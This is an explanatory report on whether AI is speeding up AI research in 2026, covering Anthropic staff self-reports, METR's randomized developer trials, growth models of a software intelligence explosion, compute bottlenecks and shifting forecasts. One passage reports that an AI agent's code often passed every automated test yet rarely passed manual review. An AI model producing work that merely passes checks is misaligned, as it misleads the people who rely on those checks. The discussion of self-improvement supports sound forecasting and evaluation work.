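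### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Models improve through both more training compute and better methods, and AI has not made compute grow faster. If each normally supplies half of the progress, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

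Finding better methods also takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

With compute unchanged, improving methods twice as fast would take four times as much labour, and three times as fast would take nine times as much. Cotra raises the latter figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. Ten times as much labour here means each researcher working ten times as fast at everything, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would lose time to coordination.

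The result depends heavily on the assumption that discovery grows with the square root of labour. Tripling discovery would require 39 times as much labour if the exponent were 0.3, and about five times as much if it were 0.7.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the strongest views of the compute bottleneck, in which extra labour hardly helps without more chips, but not a bottleneck that appears later. He also points out that anyone who doubts AI caused the acceleration has to explain it another way, for example by supposing that RL made progress easier.

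Cotra's tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. But staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation also relies on assumed exponents, so the agreement does little to confirm either figure.

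### Self-reports and controlled trials

Earlier surveys at Anthropic had similar problems. Staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would mean, if taken literally, that Anthropic valued AI help as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely.

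In the same survey, four of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it. With 18 people, one changed answer moves the result by more than five percentage points. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

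The best-known reason to distrust developers' reports that AI speeds them up is an experiment by METR. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers supplied 246 real programming tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a survey, because the tasks with and without AI should be equally difficult on average.

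METR (2025) later had an AI agent attempt a small set of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. Programmers may not notice the time they spend checking and repairing such code.

The 19% figure is out of date because agents have become much better since early 2025, but the gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is still relevant. Another online commenter, wunan, cited that gap when doubting Anthropic's report that AI had doubled the productivity of its heaviest users.

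METR tried to update the trial but found that AI's growing usefulness had made it harder to run. Some developers declined to take part, and those who did tended to withhold the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take ten hours each, and AI would halve the time for four of them but make no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 80, but if the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial will find no benefit.

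METR (2026) therefore thought its new estimate was probably a lower bound. It thought only a minority of developers and tasks were affected, which limits the bias, but the missing developers probably included the most active users of AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from joining, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

### What outsiders would need to see

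A company could run a better trial on its own staff. Few researchers would agree to work without AI, but a company could randomly assign some projects the newest internal model and others the previous one. Independent reviewers could judge the results without knowing which model each team had used. If the company included every project in a group, staff could not hold back the ones where they expected the newest model to help most. The trial would measure how much each new model speeds up a project, and a self-improvement loop depends on that speedup. It would not show the effect on the company as a whole, because faster projects would still compete for the same chips.

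A record of experiments would help with that. It could include how many experiments researchers ran, how much compute each used, how long each waited for chips, and how often the results changed the next model. If AI helped researchers prepare experiments faster but the wait for chips grew by the same amount of time, the company would mainly need more chips.

Outsiders would also need a measure of how quickly training methods improve, separate from the growth in compute. A company could train models with its current and older methods, using the same amount of compute, then publish the efficiency gain for each year. Reporting these gains as an index, with the gain for 2024 set to 1, would reveal nothing about the methods. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but the company redacted them. If even an index were too sensitive to publish, a second independent evaluator could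 examine the same evidence and report whether it agreed with the first.

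## Models and forecasts of self-improvement

If AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, the faster research should produce AI systems that are better at research, which could increase the pace again. Whether each round goes faster than the last depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the 1990s, economists studied that question for human inventors, and most models of AI self-improvement adapt their equations.

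### The standard model

Let A be the level of software, measured so that doubling A halves the compute needed for the same result. Research raises A at a proportional rate of

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort. The exponent β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, the same effort produces about 30% slower growth each time A doubles.

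Human research effort has to keep growing to hold the growth rate of A steady. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as A grows if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Researchers call this case a software intelligence explosion.

With β = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 this factor is 0.87, so ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take about 5.8 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, all ten take just under three years. Under the equation, infinitely many more doublings would follow within the next year, so some limit it omits would have to stop the process.

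At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. Ten doublings, which improve software about a thousandfold, take about 20 times as long as the first, or ten years. When r is above 1, a smaller β makes progress accelerate less. With β = 0.5 and r = 1.2, ten doublings take about 7.5 times as long as the first.

### Estimates of r

AI has never done all the research, so estimates of r come from periods when people did it. If efficiency grew steadily while effort also grew, the added effort must have just offset the added difficulty. In that case r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

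In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares their range of estimates with those by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and adds a new estimate.

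| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several domains | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

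Four of the six ranges include values on both sides of 1, so we cannot tell from these data whether to expect an explosion or a slowdown. Tadepalli's value of r, for example, depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. He divides the logarithm of efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold a year) by the logarithm of staff growth at frontier companies (about 2.4-fold a year), which gives 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. The efficiency figure pools four estimates that range from 1.09-fold to 3.2-fold a year. With the same staff growth, Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold a year would give an r of about 0.5, and Ho's guess of tenfold would give about 2.7.

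The estimate of r also depends on how research effort is measured, because experiments use compute as well as people. If compute for experiments grew fivefold a year, as frontier training compute did, and counted for half of research effort, Tadepalli's efficiency figure would give an r of about 0.75.

Tadepalli also objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore sets two conditions for an explosion. The cost of running AI on the tasks it can do must fall fast enough (the r of 1.07 in the table). The share of tasks that only people can do must also shrink fast enough, or those tasks will slow down the rest.

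For the second condition, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. The resulting figure is 3.45, far above the required 1, but it is probably too high. At that pace, five doublings would take less than two years and leave people with 1% of the work they do now. METR's tasks also have clear goals, unlike much of research.

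Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing the importance of efficiency, which was the weaker condition in 80% of them. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Better data on efficiency would therefore do more than any other measurement to resolve whether an explosion would occur.

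### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether the partial automation of AI research in 2026 is enough for self-improvement to sustain itself. It starts with an r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs, of 1, since both seem to have tripled each year. From the relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it estimates that about 15% more efficiency corresponds to one ECI point. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, because with a smaller gain each round of improvement adds less than the one before.

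The paper then assumes that Claude made Anthropic staff four times as productive, as they reported. Claude had gained about 16 ECI points since early 2025, when any benefit was uncertain, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, even though the fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the paper argues that the benefit per point is probably rising. For the latest models, it could be closer to 15%, or above it.

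A loop may pass the test only for a while. If AI can improve only some parts of training, the other parts soon account for most of the cost. Some improvements also have limits. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. The paper calls the likely result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI starts to improve the parts it could not before.

### Compute as a bottleneck

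The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI can supply more researchers but not more chips for their experiments. How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as much labour and no extra compute, and the two were equally important at the start. At σ = 2, its research effort rises about 30-fold. At σ = 1, the case behind Cotra's square-root formula, it rises tenfold. At σ = 0.5, it slightly less than doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

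Above σ = 1, labour can replace compute, so an explosion only requires r to exceed 1. At exactly σ = 1, with labour supplying half of research effort, r has to exceed 2, which is higher than every central estimate in the table. Below σ = 1, compute eventually caps research effort and the loop fades whatever the value of r, unless ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

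Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can replace labour with compute should shift its spending towards compute. They inferred σ from the size of this shift. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily.

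Their second estimate changed only one thing, counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because a test on a model the size of GPT-2 may reveal little about a much larger one. The result was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional labour is useless without more experiments.

The two results differ because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. For example, if the price of compute falls to a tenth while frontier models come to need 100 times as much of it, a frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. If they wanted raw compute, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. If they wanted frontier experiments,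 they were spending more on something whose price had risen faster than wages, which suggests that they could not do without it.

The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption in effect fixes the number of frontier experiments, which the second estimate depends on. A different way of calculating the price of compute lowered the first estimate from above 1 to 0.89. That change matters a great deal for the question of an explosion, although Whitfill and Wu treat the results of all their checks as similar.

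One reply to the objection is that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-sized result, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute it would have used for one. A single gain like this raises the cap without removing it, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests. Another reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. This works if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability, but not if they need to test ideas on models near the frontier, because developers also use every saving to make the frontier models stronger.

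Compute need not stay fixed either, because better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, although factories and power stations take time to build. As Davidson argued from METR's assessment of Anthropic, the compute limit does not seem to have been binding yet in 2026.

OpenAI's use of compute supports the same conclusion. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. AI workers and experiments compete for the same chips, so OpenAI evidently thought at least the first large addition of AI labour was worth more than the experiments it could have run instead. This is only weak evidence about the value of the next addition.

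### Davidson's argument on scale-dependent algorithms

Algorithms that help more in larger training runs are a further reason to doubt high estimates of r. Davidson illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts. Suppose researchers discover the design when training runs use 10^22 FLOP, and it saves very little compute at that size. The company then scales up 1,000-fold, and the same design makes training four times as efficient. An analyst who compares the old and new models credits the whole fourfold gain to better algorithms, although it also depended on the increase in compute. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay nearly constant, so newly discovered algorithms would not become more efficient through scaling. Past efficiency growth therefore overstates the numerator of the ratio that defines r.

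Davidson accepts all this but thinks the correction is small, because he expects companies to compare recipes only a few months apart. His worked example used a gap of a full year, and the measured gain fell from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. That is a drop of about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, and it lowers r by the same proportion. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 1.14 and still imply an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, below the threshold of 1. Most of the central estimates are not comfortably above 1, so a correction of that size would not be small for them.

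His defence also applies to measurements that companies have not published. Outsiders rely on records of released models, some covering more than a decade in which compute grew enormously, and scale dependence distorts these estimates most. Removing every scale-dependent gain leaves growth of about 9% a year, the lowest of Tadepalli's four figures, which would make r about 0.1. That overcorrects, because an explosion would begin with today's very large training runs, where a new scale-dependent algorithm could give much of its benefit immediately. The right measure is how much new algorithms help at the current scale, which Davidson asks companies to publish.

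### How forecasts moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has publicly revised its forecasts several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that rate, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of within 2027. By July, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%.

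Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut his estimate of the horizon such a system would need, from three years of human work to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

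Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates only slightly in their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any would, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Roughly, AI meets this standard when a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without any AI.

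METR's report on Anthropic changed this within three months. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They calculated from METR's figures that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

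The forecasters' methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods use the same METR estimate or the same reports from Anthropic's staff. METR would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up were 1.3 instead of 2, in which case AI's share would be about 1.2, much closer to what the forecasters had expected. The forecasters also could not work out why their model had been so wrong. After such a large error, the model is a poor guide to later progress, even when adjusted to fit the new observation.

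In the May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human help, and a 30% chance for 2027. He based this on public tests. In one, small open models fine-tuned by AI agents scored 25% to 28% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 51% for versions trained by people. Clark argued that AI research is mostly patient engineering, which AI already does well, and that the rest is rare creative ideas. He did not expect full automation in 2027 because AI had not yet shown much of that creativity. If it has not happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

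*Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that OpenAI had met its goal of an automated research intern and gave a target, rather than a probability, for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target appears not to have moved during the year, since *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a Hyperdimensional essay from early 2026, already described OpenAI as planning a fully automated research workforce in about two years. The AI Futures Project's dates moved from later than OpenAI's at the start of the year to earlier than OpenAI's by the end.

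Pachocki's public statements have also become more specific. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, he called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. In November, after loss had fallen steeply, he suggested that AI could produce a large number of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. He can see unreleased results, but his company benefits if investors expect rapid progress.

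### Sceptical forecasts

In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record on other questions, gave it 8%. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed falls short of a tripling and covers only one company. But it is much closer to a tripling after 14 months than an 8% chance would suggest.

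Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, a far more demanding milestone than an automated AI researcher, so part of the gap between him and Kokotajlo is about what happens after research is automated. Hyperdimensional questions how much automated research would achieve. If people were already finding most of the practical efficiency gains, a vast number of AI researchers might raise the yearly improvement by only 20%, or at most double it. The essay still predicted faster progress in 2026 than in any earlier year, partly because much larger data centres were about to open.

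### The place of continual learning and data efficiency

Most of these forecasts do not depend on continual learning. The AI Futures Project extrapolates research taste, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the share of tasks that AI handles at Anthropic, none of which requires a model to keep learning after release. Clark identifies creativity as the missing ingredient. Pachocki's suggestion concerns advances in pretraining, some of which could be in data efficiency.

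The growth models define better software as software that needs less compute. By that definition, the ensembles that Kim and colleagues trained are not progress, because they use thousands of times more compute to learn from the same text. But if text runs short, a method like theirs could be what allows models to improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes data as a separate input, but it found almost no figures on how much companies spend on data.

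The paper also allows for an acceleration that stays narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at optimising code and training runs while people still do most of the work elsewhere. Such a system could move beyond this stage by discovering a highly sample-efficient algorithm that updates a model's parameters while people use it. Continual learning would then result from self-improvement, as the *AI 2027* co-author who debated Patel expected. Patel thinks a system without a child's ability to learn could not make that discovery. If he is right, automated research in 2027 and 2028 should keep producing faster code and cheaper training without getting closer to a model that learns on the job.
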